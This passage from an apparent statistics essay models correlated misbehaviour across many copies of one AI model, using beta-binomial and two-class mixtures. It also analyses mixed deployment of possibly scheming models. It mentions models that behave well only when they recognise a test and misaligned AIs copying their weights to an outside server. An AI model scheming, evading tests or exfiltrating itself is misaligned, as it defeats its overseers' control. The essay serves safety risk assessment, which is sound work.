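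To fix this, we give each role its own misbehaviour rate. The formula then has one factor of the form θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for each role, with that role's own counts, and μ becomes a joint distribution over all the rates, because the roles still share their weights. Suppose that a sound model misbehaves in 1% of episodes in either role, that a flawed one misbehaves in 10% of coding episodes and 5% of reviewing episodes, and that the prior probability of a flaw is 10%. A reviewer then misbehaves with probability 1.4%. If a coder misbehaves, the probability of a flaw rises to about 53%, and the probability that a reviewer misbehaves rises to 3.1%, even though no reviewer has been observed. A single rate for both roles would give the wrong forecasts for each, and unrelated rates would ignore the coder's behaviour when forecasting the reviewer's.

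Exchangeability depends on what the evaluator knows. If the logs don't record roles, and the system assigns each copy a role independently at random, the role is part of the context, and one θ, averaged over the roles, is enough.

Another kind of partial exchangeability arises when an evaluator tests every combination of several system prompts and several tasks and records the outcomes in a grid, with a row for each prompt and a column for each task. She can permute whole rows or whole columns, but not single cells, because cells in one row share a prompt and cells in one column share a task. Bassan and Scarsini prove that if such a grid could be extended without limit, the correlation between two cells in different rows and columns is never negative and never exceeds the correlation within a row or within a column. The first of these correlations reflects whatever the whole grid shares,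 including the weights.

### Silent model updates

A provider may replace a model under the same name without announcing it. The episodes before and after the change then come from different weights, and their order carries information. If the old model misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes and the new one in 5%, an evaluator who pools 500 episodes from each should expect an overall rate of 2.55%. This is far above the old model's rate and only about half the new model's, which is the rate to expect in later episodes.

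Under exchangeability, given the total number of failures, every arrangement of them is equally likely, and evaluators can check this without knowing θ. For example, if 10 of 1,000 exchangeable episodes fail, the probability that all 10 failures lie in the second half is about one in a thousand. Such a result is good evidence that something changed, though it might have been the users' tasks or the system prompt instead of the weights.

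If the provider publishes version identifiers, the evaluator can split the data by version and give each version its own θ, with a joint prior as for the roles, because an updated model usually shares much with its predecessor. If the date of the change is unknown, the evaluator computes the probability of the data for each possible date and averages the results, weighting each date by its prior probability. If the provider instead sends each request at random to one of two versions, in fixed proportions and independently of other requests, the episodes remain exchangeable, and their θ is the average of the two versions' rates, weighted by those proportions.

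### Temperature zero

Repeated runs of a prompt at temperature zero give the same text, apart from small rounding effects, so *d*(*c*) is close to 0 or 1 in most contexts. These runs are still exchangeable, but the rate they share is specific to that prompt, not common to the whole fleet.

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 prompts 20 times each at temperature zero and sees no failures. If she treats the 1,000 outputs as independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But the repeats add almost no information, so she has only about 50 trials, which raises the bound to about 5.8%. Reusing one random seed at a higher temperature causes the same problem.

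The evaluator can restore independence given the weights by counting contexts instead of outputs and drawing a new context from *q* for every trial. This works even if the model has no randomness of its own, because the variation comes from the contexts. If the deployed fleet runs at a higher temperature, the evaluator also has to test at that temperature.

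## The beta-binomial model of failures across a fleet

To calculate the probability of any pattern of failures with de Finetti's integral, we need a distribution for the misbehaviour rate θ. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. The number of failures in *n* episodes then has a beta-binomial distribution. From here on, μ stands for the mean of θ's distribution rather than the whole distribution, as it did in de Finetti's formula.

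### One draw of the rate, then many episodes

The model has two stages. Training draws θ once from Beta(α, β), which has the density

f(θ) = θᵅ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β).

The beta function B(α, β) is the area under the numerator between 0 and 1, so dividing by it makes the total probability 1. The beta curve represents an evaluator's uncertainty about θ. The fleet runs *n* episodes, and each misbehaves independently with probability θ.

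Litters of laboratory animals have the same structure, and *Estimation of Parameters in the Beta Binomial Model* (Tripathi, Gupta and Gurland, 1994) uses them as an example. The survival rate of pups varies from litter to litter, but pups in the same litter share a rate. A trained model corresponds to a litter, and an episode to a pup.

With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the mean rate μ = α/(α + β) is 0.1/10, or 1%. The density is highest near zero and falls steadily towards 1. Half of the probability lies below a rate of 0.006%, far below the mean, while about 6% lies above a rate of 5%. An evaluator with these beliefs expects training to produce a model that almost never misbehaves, but allows a small chance of one that misbehaves often.

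For a known θ, the probability of exactly *k* failures is the binomial C(*n*, *k*) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the density and integrating over θ gives

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) / B(α, β) × ∫₀¹ θᵅ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ dθ.

The integral is another beta function, with α + *k* in place of α and β + *n* − *k* in place of β. Therefore

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*) / B(α, β).

For *k* = 0, this simplifies to a product with one factor for each episode:

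P(0) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1).

With 1,000 episodes, the chance of no failure is 9.9/10 × 10.9/11 × … × 1,008.9/1,009, or about 0.63. If the episodes were independent with a known failure rate of 1%, it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The first factor is 0.99 in both products, but the later beta-binomial factors approach 1 because each episode without a failure makes a low θ more plausible.

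### Mean, variance and overdispersion

Given θ, the expected number of failures *K* is *n*θ, so the overall mean is *n*μ. In the example this is 10, the same as for independent episodes.

The variance has two sources. Even if θ were known, the count would vary by chance, with variance *n*θ(1 − θ). Uncertainty about θ also makes the expected count uncertain. The law of total variance adds the two:

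Var(*K*) = E[*n*θ(1 − θ)] + Var(*n*θ).

Both terms depend on the variance of θ. The mean of θ² is B(α + 2, β)/B(α, β), which simplifies to α(α + 1)/[(α + β)(α + β + 1)]. Subtracting μ² leaves

Var(θ) = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1).

Dividing by μ(1 − μ) gives the intraclass correlation, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The mean of θ(1 − θ) is μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), so

Var(*K*) = *n*μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) + *n*²μ(1 − μ)ρ = *n*μ(1 − μ)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

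In the example, ρ is 1/11. Chance contributes 1,000 × 0.0099 × 10/11 = 9 to the variance in the number of failures, and the unknown rate contributes 1,000² × 0.0099/11 = 900. The total variance is 909, so the standard deviation is about 30 failures. If episodes were independent, the variance would be 9.9 and the standard deviation about 3.1.

Statisticians call this excess over the binomial variance overdispersion. Ignoring it makes results look more certain than they are. *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* (Young-Xu and Chan, 2008) cites a simulation with 10,000 overdispersed data sets, in which a test that should have had a 5% false positive rate had a 44% rate.

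A simpler correction, the quasi-binomial approach, multiplies the binomial variance by a constant. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* compares it with the beta-binomial model and notes that the two agree when all groups have the same size. They differ across fleets of different sizes because the beta-binomial factor, 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, grows with the number of episodes, *n*. The factor is about 92 for 1,000 episodes but about 2,700 for 30,000, so a constant that suits a small trial would badly understate the uncertainty about a large deployment.

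### Why a larger fleet doesn't average out the risk

Dividing the variance of the count by *n*² gives the variance of the share of episodes that fail:

Var(*K*/*n*) = μ(1 − μ)ρ + μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/*n*.

Only the term with *n* in its denominator shrinks as the fleet grows. In the example, the variance is 0.0009 + 0.009/*n*, so the standard deviation of the share falls toward, but never below, √0.0009, or three percentage points.

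| Episodes | Standard deviation of the failure share, independent | Standard deviation of the failure share, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 points | 3.15 points |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 3.01 points |
| 30,000 | 0.06 points | 3.00 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 3.00 points |

In every fleet, the share of episodes that fail converges to θ as the number of episodes grows, but the evaluator doesn't know which θ training produced. Starting more copies of one model only gives the operator a more precise estimate of that fixed rate. It doesn't average out the risk, as selling more policies does for an insurer covering independent house fires. The variance from chance differences between episodes equals the variance from uncertainty about θ when *n* = α + β, which is only 10 episodes here. For larger *n*, the uncertainty about θ dominates.

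If α + β grows while the mean stays at 1%, ρ falls towards 0 and θ concentrates at 0.01, as in the random-error model. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies repeated answers by language models, uses α + β as a "precision" parameter for this reason. If α + β shrinks towards 0 instead, ρ approaches 1 and nearly all the probability moves to values of θ near 0 and 1, as in the all-or-nothing model. The beta-binomial covers all values of ρ between these extremes.

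### What a test removes and what it leaves

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* test episodes and *k* of them fail. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of that result for each θ. Apart from constants, the product is

θᵅ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ × θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = θᵅ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

This has the form of another beta distribution, so the posterior is Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*). The evaluator adds the number of failures to α and the number of clean episodes to β. A prior that keeps its form in this way is conjugate to the binomial, which is a large part of the beta's appeal.

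The probability that the next episode misbehaves is the posterior mean,

(α + *k*)/(α + β + *n*).

The predicted failure rate is a weighted average of the prior mean μ and the observed share *k*/*n*, with weights proportional to α + β and *n* respectively. In the example, α + β = 10, so the prior has the same weight as 10 episodes, and a small amount of data can outweigh it. If the first episode fails, the predicted rate rises from 1% to 1.1/11, or 10%. If it doesn't fail, the rate falls only to 0.1/11, or about 0.9%. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the rate is 0.1/1,010, or roughly one in 10,000.

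A test can also reduce the uncertainty without changing the predicted rate. If 10 of 1,000 episodes fail, the prediction is 10.1/1,010, which is exactly 1% again. The forecast for the next 1,000 episodes is nevertheless much narrower than before the test:

| Test result | Predicted rate | Variance from the unknown rate | Variance from chance | Standard deviation of failures in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
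| No test | 1% | 900 | 9 | 30.1 |
| 10 failures in 1,000 | 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 failures in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Testing removes uncertainty about the weights, because all the episodes share them, but not the variation from contexts and sampling in episodes that haven't happened yet. Even if an evaluator knew θ exactly, the number of failures would still have a standard deviation of 3.1.

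Some uncertainty about the shared failure rate also remains after a test with no failures. After 1,000 clean episodes, the expected number of failures in a further 30,000 is about 3. If the rate were known to be 3 in 30,000, the fleet would have about a 5% chance of no failures. Under the posterior, that chance is about 71%, and in the other 29% of cases the fleet has about ten failures on average.

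This update applies only to the weights and the distribution of contexts that the evaluator tested. A new training run draws a new θ. If the evaluator starts with the same prior α and β for that run, the predicted rate returns to 1%, however well the old model did.

### What the beta shape assumes

The beta distribution is continuous, so it assigns zero probability to a rate θ of exactly zero. It also has only two parameters, so the mean and the correlation ρ determine the rest of its shape, including the probability of an extremely bad model. An evaluator who has thought about the mean and ρ may not have intended to set that probability.

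The formula for the variance doesn't depend on the shape. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms*, which concerns genetically modified crops, gives it for any distribution of rates with variance τ²:

Var(*K*) = *n*μ(1 − μ) + *n*(*n* − 1)τ².

With τ² = 0.0009, this is 9.9 + 899.1, or 909 as before. However, *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* points out that distributions with the same mean and variance can still differ in their higher moments, which describe skew and tails.

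The field-testing paper offers the logit-normal distribution as an alternative. Here the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour has a normal distribution:

log[θ/(1 − θ)] = *m* + *s* × *z*, with *z* drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Solving for θ gives θ = 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ˢᶻ⁾). The probability of *k* failures is the binomial formula averaged over *z*. This integral has no simple closed form, so a computer approximates it. The posterior isn't logit-normal either, so an evaluator can't update the prior just by adding counts to its parameters. But the evaluator can add terms to *m* + *sz* for a role, a tool or a system prompt.

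With *m* = −6.17 and *s* = 1.85, the logit-normal has nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the beta in the example. Its forecasts are still quite different:

| | Beta | Logit-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 1,000 episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of failures | 30 | 30 |
| Median rate | 0.006% | 0.21% |
| No failure in 1,000 episodes | 63% | 28% |
| Rate above 5% | 6% | 4% |
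| Rate above 50% | about 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 2,300 |

The logit-normal makes a nearly perfect model less likely than the beta does, and a model that misbehaves in most episodes many times more likely. Tests of one model can't establish which shape is right, because they provide information about only one draw of θ. Any conclusion that depends on the far tail, such as the chance that a model usually misbehaves, therefore needs checking under more than one shape.

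Other remedies keep the beta distribution but add to it. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data* extends the beta-binomial to handle outliers and an excess of zeros. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a weighted sum of several beta distributions for the success rates of different prompts, which allows more than one cluster of rates. Someone who thinks training produces either a sound model or a flawed one can use a mixture of two classes instead of a smooth curve.

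### From Skellam to language model evaluations

The beta-binomial goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician J. G. Skellam, which included data on the association of chromosomes in *Brassica*, the cabbage genus. He estimated its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. According to Tripathi and colleagues, this required printed tables of the digamma function. Young-Xu and Chan quote Skellam recommending the beta curve as a "convenient approximation" in most cases. He did not claim that rates in nature really follow one.

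In their own application, they combined 41 groups of patients taking the antifungal drug terbinafine and counted those who stopped treatment because of side effects. The fit gave α = 1.24 and β = 34.73, with a mean rate of 3.44% and a standard error of 0.59 percentage points. Treating all the patients as one large group gave a standard error of only 0.34 points. Estimating how much rates differ between groups requires data from more than one group, however many patients each group has.

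Researchers have recently applied the beta-binomial to language models, usually with a question or a prompt as the group. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and fitted a beta-binomial to each model's successes. All the fitted values of α and β were below 1, so the fitted distributions of success probability are concentrated near 0 and 1. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. With the more detailed of two prompts, the correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

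Pooling a model's 495 runs as if they were independent gave confidence intervals for performance on new problems that were about half as wide as they should have been. For performance on the same 99 problems, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation. For the median model, even unlimited runs of the same problems would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by only 14%.

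A high ρ in this experiment doesn't mean that a fleet has a high ρ. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation between runs that share a context, within one set of weights. The ρ in the fleet example is the correlation between episodes that share only the weights, for an observer who doesn't know what training produced. Using the experiment's median ρ of 0.74 in a fleet forecast would confuse the two. The triggered model, for a known set of weights, shows how much the two correlations can differ.

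The size of the chance component also depends on the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likewise splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from sampling answers. He finds that the sampling part is usually larger than the question part when two models answer the same questions. This is compatible with the programming results, because questions that are hard for both models largely cancel out of the difference between their scores.

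*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own beta prior and updates it by adding counts, as in the posterior above. It uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which prompt to run next, and needs fewer samples than running all prompts equally often. The priors are independent, so a failure on one prompt doesn't change the estimate for any other. This is convenient for measuring many separate rates, but it omits the shared uncertainty that matters for a fleet.

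The evidence that the beta-binomial improves forecasts is mixed. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to half of the problems and predicted the share of the rest that a model would pass on all five runs. The average error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for assuming the same share as in the first half. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a clearer advantage when language models judged the same items repeatedly. A binomial model underestimated their total error rate in all 42 settings, while a beta-binomial did so in 26. But on the harder of two test sets, the beta-binomial's interval for the rate of false acceptances contained the true value in only 57% of settings.

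## How the shared part changes fleet-wide outcomes

A beta curve spreads an evaluator's belief smoothly over all misbehaviour rates. Many people who worry about misalignment instead picture two possibilities, that training went badly wrong or that it didn't. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* reproduces AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's comparison of Google with a future AI company. Probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, but the instances of a particular AI model are probably either all scheming against the company or all innocent. Shlegeris concludes that many of the usual corporate security techniques are of little use at the AI company.

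### A mixture of two classes

The two-class mixture expresses this picture. With probability π, training has produced a systematically misaligned model, which misbehaves in a random episode at the rate θ₁. Otherwise the model is sound and misbehaves at a much lower rate, θ₀. Episodes are independent given the weights, so the probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* episodes is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × [π θ₁ᵏ (1 − θ₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π) θ₀ᵏ (1 − θ₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

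If π is 1%, θ₁ is 0.9 and θ₀ is 0.001, the marginal probability of misbehaviour is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999, or about 1%. Nine tenths of that comes from the misaligned class, even though the model has only a 1% chance of being in it. The 1% is only an illustration, because the value of π has to come from outside the formula.

A single episode without misbehaviour, in a context like those of deployment, would lower the probability of the misaligned class from 1% to 0.1%. These numbers therefore apply mainly to a model that nobody has tested, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

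Reliability engineers have used a similar structure for machines. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* describes Vesely's proposal, in which each component fails at its own constant rate and occasional shocks hit the whole system. After a shock, each component fails independently with probability *p*. The shock corresponds to bad training and *p* to θ₁, but shocks recur, while training happens only once.

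### Three forecasts for 1,000 episodes

The table compares three models of the same fleet. In the first, episodes are independent with a known rate of 1%. In the second, the rate comes from the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, and in the third from the two-class mixture.

| Outcome in 1,000 episodes | Independent | Beta | Two-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 30 | 89 |
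| At least one failure | 99.996% | 37% | 64% |
| Between 5 and 20 failures | 97% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 100 or more failures | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 or more failures | 10⁻⁷⁰³ | 0.003% | 1.0% |

As with the two readings of a 1% risk, correlation between copies leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but lowers the chance that anything goes wrong. It also raises the chance of mass failure from practically zero to a level worth planning for.

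The expected number of failures is also a poor guide to what will happen. If episodes are independent, a fleet almost always has roughly ten failures. The two-class mixture also averages ten, but a fleet almost never has close to that number, because sound weights produce about one failure and misaligned weights produce about 900.

The two mixtures also differ from each other, and which one is more pessimistic depends on the number of failures considered. Compared with the two-class model, the beta model makes 100 or more failures more than twice as likely, but 500 or more about 400 times less likely.

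In a larger fleet that runs 30,000 episodes, even sound weights with a failure rate of 0.001 fail about 30 times. At least one failure is therefore practically certain under the two-class model, but has a 55% chance under the beta model. The chance that at least half of all episodes fail barely changes, and is still 1% under the two-class model.

All of this assumes that every episode runs regardless of earlier failures. If the episodes run one after another and the operator can recognise misbehaviour, stopping after the first few failures prevents most of the 900. If the operator launches all the copies at once, or if the misbehaviour is hard to see, all 900 failures still occur.

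### Harm functions

Whether correlation makes a fleet safer depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. A harm function gives the amount of harm for each possible number of failures.

If it is linear, every failure costs the same, so the expected harm is equal in all three columns.

For some harms, a single failure does all the damage, as when one copy publishes a secret key. Expected harm is then proportional to the chance of at least one failure. Of the three cases, independence gives the highest expected harm and the beta gives the lowest, because the beta assigns a high probability to weights that almost never misbehave.

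Other harms occur only when enough copies misbehave. If copies approve changes to a program by majority vote, bad votes affect the outcome only if they form a majority. With 1,000 voters, a bad majority is almost impossible under the independent model but has a probability of 1% under the two-class model.

Convexity explains the pattern. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over an uncertain quantity is at least the function's value at the average of that quantity. For a concave function, it is at most that value. The chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, is concave in θ. In the example it climbs from 0 to 63% as θ goes from 0 to 0.001, and it is above 99.99% when θ is 0.01. With the average rate held fixed, moving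 probability to very high rates therefore adds little to the chance of at least one failure, while moving the matching probability near zero lowers it substantially.

The convex order uses the same idea to rank distributions. One random quantity is smaller than another in this order if every convex function has a smaller or equal average under it. *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (2025) states that, among quantities between 0 and 1 with a given mean, a constant is the smallest and a quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1 is the largest. A constant θ gives the independent model, and a θ that is always 0 or 1 gives the all-or-nothing model. If harm is a convex function of the number of failures, its expected value given θ is also convex in θ, so these two models give the lowest and the highest expected harm possible at a 1% rate.

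Cousin and Laurent (2008), in *Comparison results for exchangeable credit risk portfolios*, apply this to borrowers who may default on their loans. They show that the convex order of the mixing distributions (here, the distributions of θ) characterises an order of dependence among the defaults. They can then compare, among other things, stop-loss premiums, which are the prices of insurance that pays only for losses above a set level. Finite groups don't require de Finetti's mixture. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) shows that, for a given mean, the total is again largest in the convex order when the variables are either all 1 or all 0.

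Insurance that covers every failure beyond the hundredth in the 1,000-episode fleet would pay for an average of 1.5 failures with the beta and 8 with the two-class mixture. But the convex order doesn't rank either mixture above the other, because the two-class mixture has the larger variance and only the beta gives any probability, though very little, to rates above 0.9. The order doesn't apply to threshold harms, because the chance of crossing a threshold is S-shaped in θ, convex at first and then concave. The beta can therefore be worse at a threshold of 100 failures and better at 500.

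Safety standards often ignore these distinctions because they limit the failure probability of a single item. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) raises this problem for ageing US nuclear weapons. In a population of 1,000 weapons that each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that 130 or more fail is 0.0013 if they fail independently. If they all fail from a common cause, that chance is 0.1, which is also the chance that all 1,000 fail. Darby argues that acceptance criteria should address the total number of items that can fail.

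Darby proposes a quick screen that treats any shared degradation as certain failure. To pass, the share of susceptible items must not exceed the failure probability that the standard allows for one item, so at most 100 of the 1,000 weapons could be susceptible. A fleet of AI copies could never pass such a screen against faults in the weights, because every copy has the same weights. The fleet would need the slower evaluation that Darby prescribes for cases that fail, with separate best estimates for common-cause and independent failure. In the two-class mixture, these would be estimates of π, θ₁ and θ₀.

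### What the mean and the correlation leave open

The beta and the two-class mixture in the first table differ in intraclass correlation ρ (0.09 and 0.81, respectively) as well as in shape. To separate the two effects, the next table adds distributions of θ that have the same ρ as one or the other. The mean rate is about 1% in every row.

| Distribution of θ | ρ | At least one failure in 1,000 | 500 or more |
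|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 8.3% chance of 0.11, otherwise 0.001 | 0.09 | 66% | 10⁻²⁰⁶ |
| 0.093% chance of 0.991, otherwise 0.0091 | 0.09 | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| 1% chance of 0.9, otherwise 0.001 | 0.81 | 64% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.0024, 0.234) | 0.81 | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The last two rows give the same prediction about mass failure but opposite predictions about whether the fleet will have at least one failure. The first three rows differ on both. Even an evaluator who knows the mean and the correlation exactly can't tell whether at least one failure is unlikely or nearly certain.

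If a fleet has ten expected failures, the probability of 500 or more is at most 10/500, or 2%, by Markov's inequality, whatever the distribution of failures. If ρ is 0.09, Cantelli's inequality lowers this upper bound to about 0.4%, but neither inequality gives a lower bound.

Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, calculate the full range of possible values for the 99% quantile of defaults among 100 exchangeable borrowers. This quantile is the smallest number such that the probability of having at most that many defaults is at least 99%. If each borrower defaults with probability 1.7% and nothing else is known, the quantile can be anywhere from 1 to 100. Fixing the correlation at 1/6 only narrows the range to 2–55, and the beta mixture gives 29. At a correlation of 1/2, the range is 1–93 and the beta mixture gives 57.

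These limits follow from the fact that every distribution with the given mean and correlation is a weighted average of simple ones, each with at most three possible totals. The extreme quantiles occur among the simple ones. Some distributions within the limits exist only for finite groups and are not mixtures of independent trials, so the range may be somewhat narrower for copies whose episodes are independent given the model's weights.

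Quantiles can also mislead by missing rare events with many failures. When the default probability is 0.3%, the 99% quantile of the beta mixture falls from 9 to 4 to 0 as the correlation rises from 1/6 to 1/2 to 5/6, because defaults become concentrated in events rarer than one in a hundred. The two-class fleet shows the same effect more abruptly. Its 99% quantile is 5 failures when π is 0.9% and about 887 when π is 1.1%. At π = 0.9%, a developer could truthfully report 99% confidence in no more than five failures while there was a 0.9% chance of about 900.

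*Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) offers the rule of thumb that the tail of the mixing distribution determines the tail of the count, while the default probability and the correlation matter most outside the extreme percentiles. The first part agrees with the table, but the second doesn't. The chance of at least one failure is hardly an extreme percentile, but it ranges from 37% to 99.99% at the same mean and correlation.

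In *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado used the prices of credit derivatives on 30 August 2005 to infer how many of fifty Japanese companies investors expected to default. For comparison, they gave three standard models the same mean, 1.65%, and the same correlation, 6.55%. The models were the beta-binomial, a model with a common normally distributed factor, and a mixture of two binomials with rates *p* and 1 − *p*, like the third row of the last table.

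Only the mixture of two rates had a hump at fifty defaults. In that model, three defaults make the next one practically certain, while in the beta-binomial they raise its probability to only about 19%. All three models fitted the market-implied distribution poorly, because it had a second, smaller peak somewhere between 10 and 17 defaults, and after five defaults the probability of another levelled off at about 35%. These are investors' expectations about companies, so they aren't direct evidence about AI models, but they give us reason not to assume that shared failures must be either smoothly spread or all-or-nothing. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) also notes that models with a common normal factor typically underestimate how strongly asset returns move together in the extremes.

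### Replacing copies with different models

Starting more copies of a model doesn't weaken the correlation that comes from shared weights, but running several different models might. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* analyses that choice with a small formal model in which each unit is a separate AI model, rather than a copy of one, and either schemes or is aligned.

A hidden variable with two values, the latent bit, records whether the models' shared training process tends to produce schemers, which it does with probability π. Each model independently has probability ε of turning out contrary to that tendency. If there are many models, the share of schemers is close to 1 − ε when the process tends to produce schemers and close to ε when it doesn't. This is the two-class mixture again, with θ₁ = 1 − ε and θ₀ = ε. When ε is zero, either all the models scheme or none do.

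A danger function *c* × *x*^η gives the probability of catastrophe when a share *x* of the models are schemers. The constant *c* is the probability when all of them are. The exponent η controls the curvature, so danger is convex if η is above 1 and concave if it is below 1. Averaging over the latent bit gives

P(catastrophe) = π*c*(1 − ε)^η + (1 − π)*c*ε^η.

Suppose π = 0.1 and *c* = 1. Without diversification, the probability is 0.10 for every η. With diversification, ε = 0.1 and η = 3, it falls to 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.074. With the same ε but η = 0.5, it rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.32, or 0.38, nearly four times the probability without diversification.

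The second result combines the effect of correlation with that of a higher expected share of schemers. Because π is below one half, random reversals turn aligned models into schemers more often than they turn schemers into aligned models, so the expected share of schemers rises from 10% to 18%. To isolate the effect of correlation, we can keep the share at 0.9 when the process is bad but lower it to 0.011 when the process is good, which holds the expected share at 10%.

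| Curvature of danger | No diversification | ε = 0.1 | Diversified, expected share held at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 3 (convex) | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| η = 1 (linear) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| η = 0.5 (concave) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The last column shows the effect of weaker correlation alone. By Jensen's inequality, danger falls when the function is convex, stays the same when the function is linear, and rises when the function is concave. The rest of the increase in the bottom row comes from having more schemers.

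With a convex function, diversification can lower the probability of catastrophe even when it adds schemers. At η = 3, the best value of ε is 0.25. The expected share of schemers triples to 30%, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.056 because it is no longer possible for nearly all models to scheme. Diversifying further raises the probability, which reaches 0.125 at ε = 0.5.

The formula also assumes a large number of models, while a real operator would have a handful. With five models, and again η = 3 and ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.086 instead of 0.074. It is higher because the share of schemers can by chance be well above its expected value, and with a convex danger function, high shares add more danger than low shares remove.

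*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, the predecessor of that post, has an example of the method's limits. An operator can choose among one trusted type of AI and nine more suspicious ones. There is a 20% chance that all types scheme, a 20% chance that none do, and a 60% chance that they scheme independently, the trusted type with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 20%. With η = 5, running only the trusted type gives a 26% probability of catastrophe, and the best mixture gives about 20%. The mixture removes nearly all of the six percentage points from the independent case but none of the 20 points from the case in which all types scheme.

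### Is danger convex?

The outcome then depends on the shape of the danger function. Both posts argue that it is probably convex, because one honest AI is more likely to be enough for safety than one schemer is to be enough for catastrophe. An honest minority could reveal a conspiracy or point to a hidden flaw in code that other models have written. A scheming minority could leak secrets or corrupt the research that everybody else relies on, and the earlier post counts these possibilities among its best reasons for concavity. If one randomly chosen AI makes a single decisive choice, the function is exactly linear.

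A comment on the earlier post gives a numerical example. Suppose a fleet of only misaligned AIs has a 30% chance of copying its own weights to an outside server. If the fleet is equally likely to be wholly misaligned or wholly aligned, the risk is 15%. A fleet in which a misaligned AI takes half of all actions is better only if its risk is below 15%. The commenter thinks that halving the number of opportunities probably lowers the risk very little. An aligned AI that watches the other half should lower it more, but the commenter isn't sure that this is enough to halve the risk, and suggests measuring it. Convexity is therefore an unsettled empirical question even for a well-defined threat.

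### When diversification helps against concave danger

*Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* also claims that any diversification hurts if η is below 1. Its own formula contradicts this. Differentiating with respect to ε shows that a small increase in ε lowers the probability of catastrophe exactly when

π(1 − ε)^(η−1) > (1 − π)ε^(η−1).

If π is 0.9 and η is 0.5, the probability of catastrophe at ε = 0.4 is 0.9 × √0.6 + 0.1 × √0.4, or 0.76, compared with 0.90 without diversification.

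Between these two values, the probability first rises and then falls. A small amount of diversification does make the outcome worse, raising the probability to about 0.906 at ε = 0.012, but the probability drops below its starting value once ε exceeds about 0.048. The post's claim is right for very small amounts of diversification, because the right-hand side of the condition grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If π is at most one half, the claim is right for every ε up to one half. If π is greater than one half, so that training is more likely than not to produce a schemer, the claim fails once ε is large enough.

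The exception is consistent with the convexity argument, because the improvement comes from a lower average share of schemers. When most models are schemers, random reversals turn more schemers into aligned models than aligned models into schemers, and the expected share of schemers falls from 90% to 58%. If the expected share stayed fixed, Jensen's inequality would again rule out any gain under a concave danger function. An operator who thought that training produces schemers nine times out of ten would do better not to deploy the models than to diversify them.

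## Time to first misbehaviour across parallel copies

A count of failures leaves out when each one happened, which an operator monitoring the copies also knows. If a thousand copies have run for three months without an incident, the operator may want to know how much safer the fourth month is. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that doctors use for times to death and engineers use for times to breakdown, addresses such questions.

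### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

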